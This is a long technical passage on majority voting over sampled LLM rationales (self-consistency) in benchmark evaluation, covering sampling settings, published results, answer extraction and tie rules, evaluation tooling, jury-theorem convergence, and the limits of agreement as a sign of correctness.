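The evaluator could also give more weight to replies to which the model assigns higher probability. Wang's group tried this with PaLM on GSM8K. Weighting each reply by its average probability per token gave 74.1%, almost the same as the 74.4% from a plain count, because the averages were nearly equal. Weighting by the probability of the whole reply gave only 59.9%. That probability is a product over all the tokens, so it can differ greatly between replies, and a few replies can decide the vote. The plain count is simpler and also works with models whose providers do not reveal token probabilities.

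### Choosing the temperature

At a temperature near zero, all n replies are nearly the same, so the vote returns the greedy answer but takes n times the compute. Raising the temperature makes the rationales more varied but also makes each one more likely to contain a mistake. This risk grows with the length of the rationale. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious error, a rationale of 100 tokens has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a rationale of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance. A model may correct some of these errors, but a temperature that suits short rationales may still be too high for long ones.

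Evaluators often reduce this risk by excluding improbable tokens. *Top-k sampling* draws only from the k most probable tokens. *Nucleus sampling*, or top-p, draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Wang's group sampled at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 and set k to 40 for most of their models. When they varied the temperature, k and p on GSM8K, voting still helped across the settings they tried. However, their models wrote short rationales, and they capped GPT-3's replies at 128 tokens, so the result may not apply to a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens.

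For a current model, the developer's recommended settings are a good starting point. An evaluator who wants to tune them should compare two or three temperatures on a separate set of questions, because picking the best temperature on the benchmark itself would inflate the score. The comparison should use the voted score, since the best temperature for a single reply may be too low for a vote. The published result should give k and p as well as the temperature, because all three affect which tokens the model is likely to sample.

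### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested Google's UL2, LaMDA and PaLM, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They repeated each 40-sample vote ten times and averaged the results. The table compares a single greedy rationale with the vote on GSM8K, AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions).

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | AQuA, greedy | AQuA, vote | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote |
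|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 4.1% | 7.3% | 23.6% | 26.9% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA | 17.1% | 27.7% | 17.7% | 26.8% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| GPT-3, first version | 14.6% | 23.4% | 18.9% | 25.6% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-3, second version | 60.1% | 78.0% | 39.8% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| PaLM | 56.5% | 74.4% | 35.8% | 48.3% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Voting helped every model on all three benchmarks, and most of the gain came from the first five or ten samples. Voting did not change accuracy when a model almost never found the right answer. When asked to join the last letters of four words, UL2 stayed at 0% and LaMDA at 8.2%.

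Voting improved accuracy even when the worked examples were faulty or absent. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the example rationales with random ones, LaMDA's greedy score on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but voting with the same faulty examples scored 23.4%. With no examples, only the prompt "Let's think step by step", voting raised PaLM's score from 43.0% to 69.2%. Voting helped much less when LaMDA wrote only equations, raising its score from 5.0% to 6.5%. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to equations being short, which leaves less room for variety.

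#### Other ways of using many replies

Generating 40 replies takes far more computation than generating one, so Wang's group also compared voting with other ways of using the extra computation. For example, sampling the same number of replies and keeping the most probable one improved on greedy decoding, but much less than voting did.

Another was *beam search*, which extends several of the most probable partial replies in parallel and returns the most probable complete one. With UL2 on AQuA, widening the search from one reply to ten lowered accuracy from 23.6% to 16.1%, while a vote among ten samples scored 25.3%. On MultiArith, beam search scored slightly higher than a vote among samples with five replies (12.0% against 11.3%) and slightly lower with ten (11.3% against 12.3%). A vote among the ten beam-search replies on AQuA scored 21.2%, less than the vote among samples, because beam search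 tends to produce similar replies.

The group also varied the prompt instead of the sampling. They put the worked examples in 40 different orders, decoded greedily each time and took the most common answer. LaMDA scored 19.2% on GSM8K this way, compared with 27.7% for 40 samples from one prompt. Voting across three different sets of examples gave 18.6%. Combining varied prompts with sampling added little for PaLM, which scored 75.4% with 40 samples spread over different sets of examples, one percentage point more than with 40 samples from a single set.

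Votes among different models did worse still. PaLM and LaMDA together scored 36.9% on GSM8K, far below the 56.5% that PaLM scored alone. With only two voters, every disagreement is a tie, so the expected score is the average of the two models' scores, or 36.8%. The result is therefore weak evidence about votes among larger groups of equally good models.

#### Tasks where one rationale lowered accuracy

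Voting also recovered some of the losses that rationales can cause. The table gives PaLM's accuracy on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Direct answer | One greedy rationale | Vote among 40 rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, first round | 69.1% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| e-SNLI | 85.8% | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| RTE | 84.8% | 79.1% | 86.3% |

The vote had 40 replies and direct answering had only one, but direct answering had little to gain from more samples. If a direct answer is a single token, greedy decoding already picks the most probable answer, and a large vote among direct replies would nearly always return the same one. Rationales may still help on a task where a single rationale does worse than direct answering, so a pilot that compares the two prompts should include a small vote if the final measurement will use one.

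#### How the baseline changes the gain

All these gains are relative to greedy decoding, and a single sampled reply can score lower than a greedy one. On AQuA, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding but averaged 19.7% with one sample. Its 40-sample vote scored 26.9%, a gain of 3.3 points over greedy decoding or 7.2 over a single sample. On MultiArith, the vote gained 4.3 points over greedy decoding or 5.5 over a single sample. AQuA offers five options per question, so guessing scores 20%, and UL2's results there are better evidence of how the baseline affects the measured gain than of how well the model reasons.

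Someone deciding whether to replace greedy decoding with a vote needs to know the gain over greedy decoding, which is the smaller gain here. Claims such as "voting added seven points" should therefore include the baseline.

### A later test on GPT-4o

Sprague's group found that rationales help mainly with calculation, so voting among them might do little for questions of fact. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, using the 14,042 test questions of MMLU. They sorted its 57 subjects into 18 that mostly need symbolic reasoning, such as college mathematics, and 39 that mostly need knowledge, such as world history. Their baseline was the first sampled reply rather than a greedy one, so the gain from voting excludes any effect of changing the sampling method. GPT-4o's accuracy was as follows.

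| Method | All subjects | Reasoning subjects | Knowledge subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 83.26% | 75.45% | 85.56% |
| One rationale | 87.86% | 90.38% | 87.12% |
| Vote among 5 | 88.64% | 91.32% | 87.85% |
| Vote among 20 | 88.93% | 91.94% | 88.04% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the rationale, which raised overall accuracy by 4.60 points. Taking 20 votes added another 1.07 points. Voting removed about 16% of the errors that remained with one rationale on the reasoning subjects, and about 7% on the knowledge subjects. Both gains were statistically significant.

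The model could give different plausible justifications even for a question that seems to need only one fact, so voting could still correct some wrong answers. But the division of subjects is rough. The knowledge group includes electrical engineering and high school statistics, where a rationale alone raised accuracy by 12.5 points, so some of that group's gain may come from calculation.

The same study found a recovery like the one in Wang's experiments. On the knowledge subjects, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 80.65% to 79.29% with one rationale, but rose to 81.65% with a vote among 20.

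The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored 84.23% with one rationale and 84.46% with 20 votes, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 86.13% and 86.88%. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at grade-school arithmetic. One possible cause is the extraction rule, which reads only the last line of a reply. If the program misreads a model's usual way of ending a reply, it will misread most of the samples, and adding votes will not correct the score. An evaluator can check for this by reading some of the replies that the program marked wrong.

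### Extracting and merging the answers

The extraction rule has to suit the way the model writes. Wang's group took the first number after "The answer is" because their worked examples all ended that way. They also cut each output at the next "Q:", since a model may invent and answer another question after answering the first. Hoshino and colleagues took the first valid option letter in the last line. This works for "Option A. 3776m", but a similar rule could count "A closer look favors C" as a vote for A.

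A poor match between prompt, model and extraction rule can lower accuracy by as much as voting raises it. In the GitHub report *fail to reproduce Deepseek-math result*, zhuqiangLu (2024) scored one DeepSeek mathematics model on GSM8K with two programs. A widely used evaluation program gave 64%, while DeepSeek's own code, which used a different prompt and extraction rule, gave 82%. With DeepSeek's prompt and extraction rule, the first program gave about 82% on a trial of 50 questions. The original 18-point gap is about the same as PaLM's gain from 40 votes.

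To see how the counting rules affect a vote, take an invented question whose correct answer is 1/2. Ten sampled replies end as follows:

- Three replies say "The answer is 1/4".
- Two say "The answer is 1/2".
- One says "The answer is 0.5".
- One puts 1/2 in a box and never writes "The answer is".
- Three reach the token limit before giving an answer.

The extraction rule looks for the phrase "The answer is", so it finds no answer in the boxed reply or in the three truncated ones. The table shows the results that four ways of counting would give for the same ten replies.

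| Counting rule | Votes for 1/2 | Votes for 1/4 | Votes for "no answer" | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare exact text, drop missing answers | 2, plus 1 for "0.5" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Merge equal numbers, drop missing answers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Merge equal numbers, count missing answers as an answer | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Merge equal numbers, also read boxed answers, drop missing answers | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

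The model's score on this question can thus be 0, 0.5 or 1 with no change in what it wrote.

**Equivalent forms.** A program can merge "1/2", "0.5" and "50%" by converting them all to numbers. It needs a tolerance for rounding, so that 0.33 can match 1/3, and a rule for units. It should merge answers before using the answer key, so that the same rules apply to right and wrong answers. If it instead pools the replies that match the key, the correct answer gets votes from every way of writing it, while a wrong answer written in three ways has its votes split. This raises the score unfairly, and a user without the key could not take the same vote.

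It is reasonable to leave replies without an answer out of the vote, because a user can also see that the answer is missing. They should still count as wrong in the single-sample score. With the best extraction rule, four of the ten replies are correct, so the single-sample score on this question is 4/10. Dividing by the seven readable answers instead would raise it to 4/7. The choice of denominator also affects agreement, which Hoshino's group calculates by dividing by the number of valid answers. A question on which no reply has an answer should stay in the benchmark and score zero.

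Dropping truncated replies can also bias the vote. If the correct solution is long and the tempting mistake is short, this removes mainly replies that would have been correct. Raising the token limit is a better remedy than sampling again until every reply has an answer, which still favors short rationales and requires generating more than n replies.

In the second row of the table, the two answers tie with three votes each, so the question earns half credit. A program that picks whichever tied answer came first would instead give 0 or 1, which is fair on average because the order of independent samples is random. Hoshino's group broke ties by choosing the first option in alphabetical order. This makes the result repeatable but always favors A over B, which could matter if a model or an answer key also favors certain letters. Ties are most common with few samples, so the rule matters more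 for a vote among four than among 40.

### How common tools count the votes

Two programs that both offer a "majority" setting may compute different scores. The open-source lm-evaluation-harness can take a vote among answers. Its *Filters* documentation describes a GSM8K task that generates 64 replies per problem and scores them in three ways: the first reply alone, a vote among the first eight, and a vote among all 64. The eight-reply score depends on which replies came first, so averaging over many subsets of eight would make it less noisy.

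The example extracts a number only if it comes directly after "The answer is", so it would find 18 in "The answer is 18" but nothing in "The answer is $18". The program then compares the extracted text exactly, so "18" and "18.0" count as different answers unless the evaluator adds a step to merge them. Cleaning up the winning answer when comparing it with the key doesn't change the vote, because the votes have already been counted.

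A failed extraction can change the result of the vote. fzyzcjy (2024) reported that a mathematics task in the program looked for the answer between dollar signs, which often surround formulas. When it found fewer than two, it took the whole reply as the answer. In a vote, each such reply would count as a separate answer, so a wrong answer shared by two other replies could beat many correct replies. If the program instead gives all failed extractions the same label, that label can win, as in the third row of the table above. Running a few replies with known problems through the program will show which of these happens.

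Evaluators who generate several replies per question have to add the vote separately. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring and Metrics*, when a task repeats each question, the program by default keeps only the first reply's score. An evaluator who requests 64 repeats without adding a vote therefore generates 64 replies but gets the score of one. Evaluators can also write a custom vote, and lm-evaluation-harness' *Custom Metrics and Filters* gives a short example that uses Python's standard counting function, which breaks ties in favor of the answer counted first. The Python library scorio has the same tie rule and counts only valid answers.

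Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute, instead grades each reply first and then combines the grades. Inspect's *Scoring Metrics* lists several ways to combine them. The default is the mean, which gives the single-sample score. The "mode" setting returns the most common grade, which is easy to confuse with the grade of the most common answer.

On question 3 of the five-question benchmark from the first section, the sampled answers were 25, 30, 25, 20 and 35, and 25 was correct. A vote among answers picks 25 and scores a full point, while a vote among grades scores zero because three of the five answers were wrong. Over all five questions, the vote among answers scores 60% and the vote among grades 40%. Apart from ties, a vote among grades can never score higher than a vote among answers, because an answer given by more than half of the replies always wins. The two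 methods agree when there are only two possible answers, and they differ most on open-ended questions where wrong answers vary widely.

Inspect also has a setting called "majority", which scores a question only if more than half of its grades are the same. With an even number of replies, this can remove evenly split questions from the score. To measure the vote described in this section, an evaluator can write a custom rule that counts the answers stored with the grades and returns the grade of the most common answer.

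Inspect's *Multiple Scorers* describes how the same software can have several models grade one reply and keep the most common verdict. This can make the grading more reliable, but it does not use several rationales from the model under test.

### Free-text answers

Exact matching fails when a correct answer can be worded in many ways. For example, "He resigned because of the scandal" and "the scandal forced him out" are the same answer. Wang and colleagues noted that voting could extend to such tasks if there were a good way to tell whether two replies agree.

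A language model can judge which replies give the same answer. The evaluator goes through the replies in order and asks the judge whether each one matches an existing group. If it does, the reply joins that group, and if not, it starts a new one. The largest group's answer becomes the final answer. For 40 replies this can take up to 780 comparisons, though far fewer if most replies agree. Vague answers can make the groups depend on the order of the replies. For example, a judge might accept that "1945" matches both "May 1945" and "June 1945", although those two contradict each other. As with numbers, the judge should not see the answer key while forming the groups.

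*Universal self-consistency*, a method that uses less computation, puts all the replies into one prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent one. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, tested it with ten replies per question, sampled at a temperature of 0.9. They first used six short-answer benchmarks, where an exact count was also possible.

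| Model | One reply | Exact count | Model picks the most consistent reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 72.2% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.0% | 77.1% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 82.7% | 82.5% |

The smaller models were poor at finding the majority. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B picked a reply with the most common answer 86.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a reply chosen at random. Oh and Lee also note that a model sometimes picks a more accurate reply that disagrees with the majority. This may help a user, but the score then depends partly on the model's ability to recognize a good solution, so an evaluator should not publish it as a majority-vote score. The extra step added 7% to 18% to the running time.

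Oh and Lee's own method compares replies without writing another prompt. They train six special tokens, add them to the end of each finished reply, and use the model's internal state at those tokens as a numerical summary of the reply. The method computes the similarity $S_{ij}$ between the summaries of replies i and j, and gives each of the N replies the score

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e^{S_{ij}/0.5}$$

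The method chooses the reply with the highest score. The exponential gives close matches more weight, so a few unusual replies have little influence. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the chosen reply gave the most common answer 99.6% of the time, and average accuracy on the short-answer benchmarks was 72.3%, about the same as the 72.2% from the exact count.

The benefits were smaller and less regular on long answers. For the same model, the method raised the share of programming problems solved on the HumanEval benchmark from 54.5% to 57.9%, and the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 39.9% to 43.5%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the HumanEval score stayed at 82.3%. The method also needs access to the model's internal states, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

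When measuring accuracy, it is often easier to change the question than to vote on free text. If the evaluator asks for an explanation followed by a name, a date or a choice from a list, the model can still reason freely and the evaluator can simply count the final answers. If the answer has to be free text, the evaluator should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions, including pairs it grouped together and pairs it kept apart, since errors of either kind can change which answer gets the most votes.

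## Predicting when a majority vote raises accuracy and when it lowers it

Voting raised accuracy in most of the experiments so far, but on question 4 of the invented benchmark it lowered the chance of a right answer from one in five to zero. The effect depends on how the model divides its probability among the possible answers. As the number of samples n grows, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, so a large enough vote raises accuracy if that answer is right and lowers it if that answer is wrong.

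### Two possible answers

The simplest case goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who asked when a jury is more reliable than a single juror. Suppose that each juror reaches the right verdict with probability p, independently of the others. If the number of jurors n is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n(p) = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

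which adds up the chances of every winning count. According to *Condorcet's jury theorem*, this probability rises toward 1 as the jury grows if p is above one half, and falls toward 0 if p is below one half.

The same formula applies to a language model that answers a yes-or-no question n times. If the model is right with probability 0.6, the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers out of five are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority vote is right with probability 0.683. This rises to 0.846 with 25 samples and 0.979 with 101. If the model is right with probability 0.4, the chances of a right and a wrong vote swap, so the vote is right with probability 0.317 with five samples, 0.154 with 25 and 0.021 with 101.

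On such a question, extra votes always push in the same direction. Two more samples can change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both new samples go to the other side. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the resulting change in accuracy for an odd n:

$$P_{n+2}(p) - P_n(p) = \binom{n}{\frac{n+1}{2}}\,[p(1-p)]^{\frac{n+1}{2}}\,(2p-1)$$

Only the last factor can be negative, so adding samples raises accuracy if p is above one half and lowers it if p is below. When p is 0.6, going from one sample to three adds 0.048 to accuracy, and going from three to five adds 0.035. As with a vote of two, adding one sample to an odd number gains nothing on average, so four samples are no better than three.

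### More than two possible answers

With more than two possible answers, the right answer can win without half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2. The right answer wins a vote of five about 51% of the time, and its chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of votes grows. If there is instead a single wrong answer with probability 0.6, single-sample accuracy is still 40%, but the right answer wins a vote of five only 32% of the time and almost never wins a very large vote. *Slim-SC* (2025) gives the condition that the right answer must be more probable than each wrong answer, though not necessarily more probable than all of them combined.

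*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Eight of 20 saved replies to a question are right, and the vote is held among nine of them, drawn at random from the 20. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong replies all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers. Evaluators cannot tell these cases apart from a log that records only whether each reply was right, so they should save the answers themselves.

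A short proof in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) explains why the most probable answer wins and how quickly. Compare its vote count with that of one rival. Each sample adds 1 to the difference if it gives the leading answer, subtracts 1 if it gives the rival, and otherwise leaves the difference unchanged. Let γ be the gap in probability between the most probable answer and the runner-up. Every rival then falls behind by at least γ per sample on average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent numbers strays from its expected value, puts the chance that a given rival catches up at no more than $e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$. With m possible answers there are m − 1 rivals, so

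$$P(\text{vote misses the most probable answer}) \leq (m-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$$

The proof does not depend on which answer is correct, so when the most probable answer is wrong, the same argument shows that the probability of a correct majority vote shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows.

Halving the lead γ quadruples the number of samples that this bound requires. The probabilities behind the lead matter as well. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, use a sharper bound that replaces $\gamma^2/2$ with

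$$s = -\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2\right)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two most probable answers. In the example with one answer at 0.4 and three at 0.2, the sharper formula brings the chance of a miss below 5% with 118 samples, while the simpler one needs 205. A contest between 0.6 and 0.4 has the same lead but settles more slowly, because every sample goes to one of the two contenders and the difference between their counts fluctuates more. Both formulas are cautious. In that contest, the sharper one allows a 13% chance of a miss with 101 samples, while the exact chance is 2%.

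A majority vote over a few samples can improve accuracy even when the most probable answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.35, one wrong answer has 0.36, and the remaining 0.29 is spread over so many other wrong answers that no two samples share one. The right answer's chance of winning rises from 35% with one sample to 38% with three, because each scattered answer gets only one vote and can at best tie. The chance is still about 45% with 100 samples, and it drops below 35% only after about 1,000. When two answers are this close, a vote of practical size may be too small for the more probable one to win almost every time.

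The accuracy that a majority vote converges to depends on the prompt and the sampling settings. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that a higher temperature slowed convergence and changed this accuracy. Changing the temperature may therefore change which answer is most probable.

### From one question to a benchmark

Majority voting may raise accuracy on some benchmark questions and lower it on others, and the benchmark score averages these changes. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a set of two-answer questions, and a 40% chance in the other half. A majority vote over five samples raises accuracy to 68.3% on the easier half and lowers it to 31.7% on the harder half, so overall accuracy stays at 50%. If the easier questions make up 70% of the set instead, overall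 accuracy is 54% with one sample and 57.3% with five, and it approaches 70% as the number of samples grows. The table compares these two mixtures with four others.

| Chance of a right answer | 1 sample | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 60.0% | 68.3% | 84.6% | 100% |
| 1 on 60% of questions, 0 on 40% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60% |
| 0.6 on half, 0.4 on half | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% |
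| 0.6 on 70%, 0.4 on 30% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 63.8% | 70% |
| 0.85 on half, 0.4 on half | 62.5% | 64.5% | 57.7% | 50% |
| 0.65 on 40%, 0.1 on 60% | 32.0% | 31.1% | 37.6% | 40% |

In the limit, each question scores either a full point or nothing, apart from exact ties. If $a_i^*$ is the model's most probable answer to question i, then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \text{majority-vote} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i^* = y_i]$$

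As the number of samples grows, the majority-vote score thus approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves this and calls the limit the "modal ceiling", after the mode, the most common value. The name is a little misleading, because a vote over a few samples can score above the limit. For example, the mixture of 0.85 and 0.4 scores 64.5% with five samples, but its limit is 50%.

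Mixtures with the same average single-sample accuracy can approach different limits under voting. Two of them start at 60%, but voting brings one to 100% and never changes the other. The any-correct score doesn't determine the limit either. It tends to 100% in every row except the one with chances of 1 and 0, whether voting raises or lowers accuracy, because the model has some chance of getting each question right.

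In two of the mixtures, accuracy changes direction as the number of samples grows. In the mixture of 0.85 and 0.4, total accuracy peaks at 64.6% with three samples and then falls. A vote of five is already right 97% of the time on the questions at 0.85, so more samples add little there, while accuracy on the questions at 0.4 keeps dropping. In the mixture of 0.65 and 0.1, total accuracy falls first and then rises, because the losses on the very hard questions come before the gains on the easier ones.

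Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found a rise and fall of this kind on real questions as the number of samples went from 2 to 1,000. They asked GPT-3.5 to check 500 factual claims, with four possible verdicts for each. On one claim, the model chose the right verdict 67% of the time, so a majority vote over many samples was right. On another, it chose the right verdict 34% of the time and one wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a majority vote over many samples was wrong.

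Such reversals make it risky to extrapolate from a small vote. Suppose an evaluator draws five samples per question and counts how many are right. Liu proves that, for two-answer questions, these counts determine the accuracy of votes with one, three and five samples, but in general not with seven or more. Adding questions to the benchmark does not help, because accuracy can rise on one set of questions and fall on another when the vote grows to seven samples, even if both sets gave identical counts with five.

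### The gap between the vote and the any-correct score

Google's Minerva had a particularly wide gap between how often the majority vote was right and how often at least one sample was right. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made it by training PaLM further on mathematical and scientific text. On MATH, the 62-billion-parameter version scored 27.6% with greedy decoding and 43.4% with a majority vote among 256 samples. At least one of the 256 samples was right on 84.5% of the problems, so on about 41% of the problems the model produced the right answer at least once but the vote did not select it.

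A correct answer counts toward the any-correct score even if the model rarely gives it. If the model answers a problem correctly 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 256 samples. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected samples from problems where the vote was wrong and only one sample had the correct answer, and estimated that 30% of these samples had reached it through faulty or incomplete reasoning. Excluding such cases, they estimated the any-correct score at more than 68%, which is still about 25 points or more above the majority-vote score.

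A larger vote would have done little to close the gap. On MATH, 64 samples gave 97% of the accuracy that the vote reached with many more, and on GSM8K 16 samples were enough, but the any-correct score continued to rise. The researchers' explanation, which fits the convergence rule, is that more samples give a better estimate of the most common answer, while the any-correct score rises because rare correct answers keep appearing.

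Bay and Yearick found a similar gap in 256 samples per problem from a small Llama model on MATH-500. Its single-sample score was about 27%, its majority-vote score 45% and its any-correct score 88%. The right answer had more than half of the votes on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the majority-vote score therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with wrong answers too scattered for any one of them to win. Applying the two-answer jury theorem, which treats all wrong answers as votes for the same rival, would have given a predicted limit of 20% instead of 45%.

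The gap can be much smaller with newer models and fewer samples. Li and Long drew nine samples per problem on MATH-500. With GPT-4.1 mini, a wrong answer got more votes than the right one 28.4% of the time, and with Qwen2.5 7B this happened 27.2% of the time. In most of these cases the right answer never appeared, and it appeared but lost on 6.6% of all problems for each model. Nine samples give rare answers fewer chances to appear than 256 do, so the comparison with Minerva exaggerates the progress. Li and Long also capped replies at 1,024 tokens, which may have lowered accuracy.

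### Why samples from one model share its mistakes

The jury theorem assumes that jurors vote independently and that each has the same chance, above one half, of being right about the case before them. A model's average accuracy on a benchmark is therefore not enough to predict the effect of voting. With enough votes, a model with 60% accuracy will approach 100% if it has a 60% chance of being right on every two-answer question, but it will stay at 60% if it always gets the same 60% of the questions right and the rest wrong.

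A majority vote can be wrong even when the samples are independent. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate sets of samples, the model's success rate on a given problem showed almost no variation beyond chance. But all the samples come from one model, with the same gaps in its knowledge and the same tendency to misread a question. Voting removes mistakes that vary between samples but keeps those that most samples repeat. For example, if the model misreads a question 70% of the time, about 14 of 20 independent samples will contain a misreading.

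Across a whole benchmark, samples on the same question therefore tend to be right or wrong together. In the Llama data, the correlation between samples was 0.40 and the model's average accuracy was about 27%. This means that a second sample on the same question is right about 56% of the time when the first is right, and about 16% of the time when the first is wrong. If accuracy were the same on every question, both figures would be about 27%.

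Different models share mistakes too. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

Tasks with many steps can make a model's errors more systematic, because an early wrong action can determine everything that follows. For this reason, voting added at most two points in the agent tasks of *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026). Voting can even lower a small model's overall accuracy. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one small model scored three points lower on MATH-500 with voting than with greedy decoding. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt two small models on most GPQA Diamond questions.

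### Predicting the effect from a pilot

An evaluator with an answer key can sometimes predict a gain from just two samples per question. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proves that a vote of three beats a single sample on average if

$$P(\text{exactly one of two replies is right}) > 2 \times P(\text{both replies are wrong})$$

In the mixture with 70% of questions at 0.6 and 30% at 0.4, these probabilities are 48% and 22%, so the test correctly predicts a gain. With half the questions at each level, they are 48% and 26%, and the test makes no prediction. The test also works when there are more than two possible answers, because a right answer with more than half of the votes always wins. Voting may still help when the condition fails. The two probabilities refer to all the questions of interest, so an evaluator who estimates them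 from a small pilot has to allow for sampling error.

On two-answer questions, a vote of three can raise or lower accuracy by at most half the rate at which two replies disagree. When Qwen2.5 7B judged at a temperature of 0.2 whether a sentence answered a question, two replies disagreed on only about 0.6% of the examples, so voting could barely change accuracy. Voting can have a larger effect when replies disagree more often. In another of Liu's tests, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether two questions were duplicates. Raising its temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 lowered single-sample accuracy but changed the effect of a five-sample vote from a loss of 0.06 points to a gain of 2.57 points.

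To predict the effect of a larger vote, the evaluator needs more samples per question and the answers themselves. For each pilot question, the evaluator compares the number of replies that give the right answer with the number that give the most common wrong one. The share of questions on which the right answer leads estimates the accuracy that the vote approaches as it grows. The result is most likely to change with more samples on questions where the lead is narrow. Gui and colleagues provide an algorithm that computes the exact average accuracy of any smaller vote from the answer counts, without listing every possible subset of replies. All these predictions require an answer key, because without one the evaluator can see that a vote has settled but not whether the winning answer is right.

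## Detecting samples that agree on a wrong answer

Users without an answer key can still see how many samples agree, but that share can overstate the chance that the answer is right. Some systems automatically accept answers with high agreement and send the rest to a stronger model. Few of the accepted answers are wrong on benchmarks where the model is usually right, but as many as half can be wrong on hard benchmarks.

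### Why people read agreement as confidence

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that wrong rationales rarely lead to the same answer. If so, samples should disagree when a model can't solve a problem. The researchers found that agreement and accuracy were highly correlated on GSM8K, and suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Treating high agreement as a sign that the answer is right is a stronger claim, because samples can also agree on a wrong answer.

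Hoshino and colleagues measured the correlation between sample agreement and correctness for GPT-4o on MMLU. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.40 with five samples and 0.42 with 20. With 20 samples, it was 0.46 on the reasoning subjects and 0.42 on the knowledge subjects. Agreement therefore helped predict correctness, but a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in correctness. GPT-4o got 89% of these questions right, so almost any rule for accepting its answers would have let through few errors.

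### High agreement on harder questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested agreement on questions that the models often got wrong. The data were 265,000 replies that 53 people in a graduate computer science course collected as an assignment. They drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models at a temperature of 1, using GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers up to 999. Agreement and correctness rose together in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

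The table shows some of the GPQA results. The first two rows compare models on one set of questions, and the last two compare prompts on another.

| Model and prompt | Average agreement | Accuracy of the vote | Questions with agreement of at least 80% | Share of those answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no rationale requested | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1, no rationale requested | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |
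| GPT-4.1 mini, no rationale requested | 80% | 52% | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, rationale requested | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |

The larger model gave the same answer across samples more often than the smaller one but was no more accurate, and nearly half of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The prompts behind that figure didn't ask for a rationale, so it is a poor guide to how often high-agreement answers are wrong when each sample includes one. Asking GPT-4.1 mini for a rationale cut the share of wrong answers at high agreement from 39% to 28%, which is still too high to accept such answers unchecked. Ding did not run the same comparison on the larger model.

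The course members wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison between the two models using known versions, with 48 questions and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 again had higher average agreement (89% versus 82%), and both models got 48% of the questions right.

Many of the wrong answers were stable. On 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who tested GPT-4.1 found it confidently wrong, meaning that at least 80% of its samples agreed and at most 30% were right. Drawing more samples or rewording the prompt would probably not have exposed these errors. The answer key may be wrong for a few of these questions.

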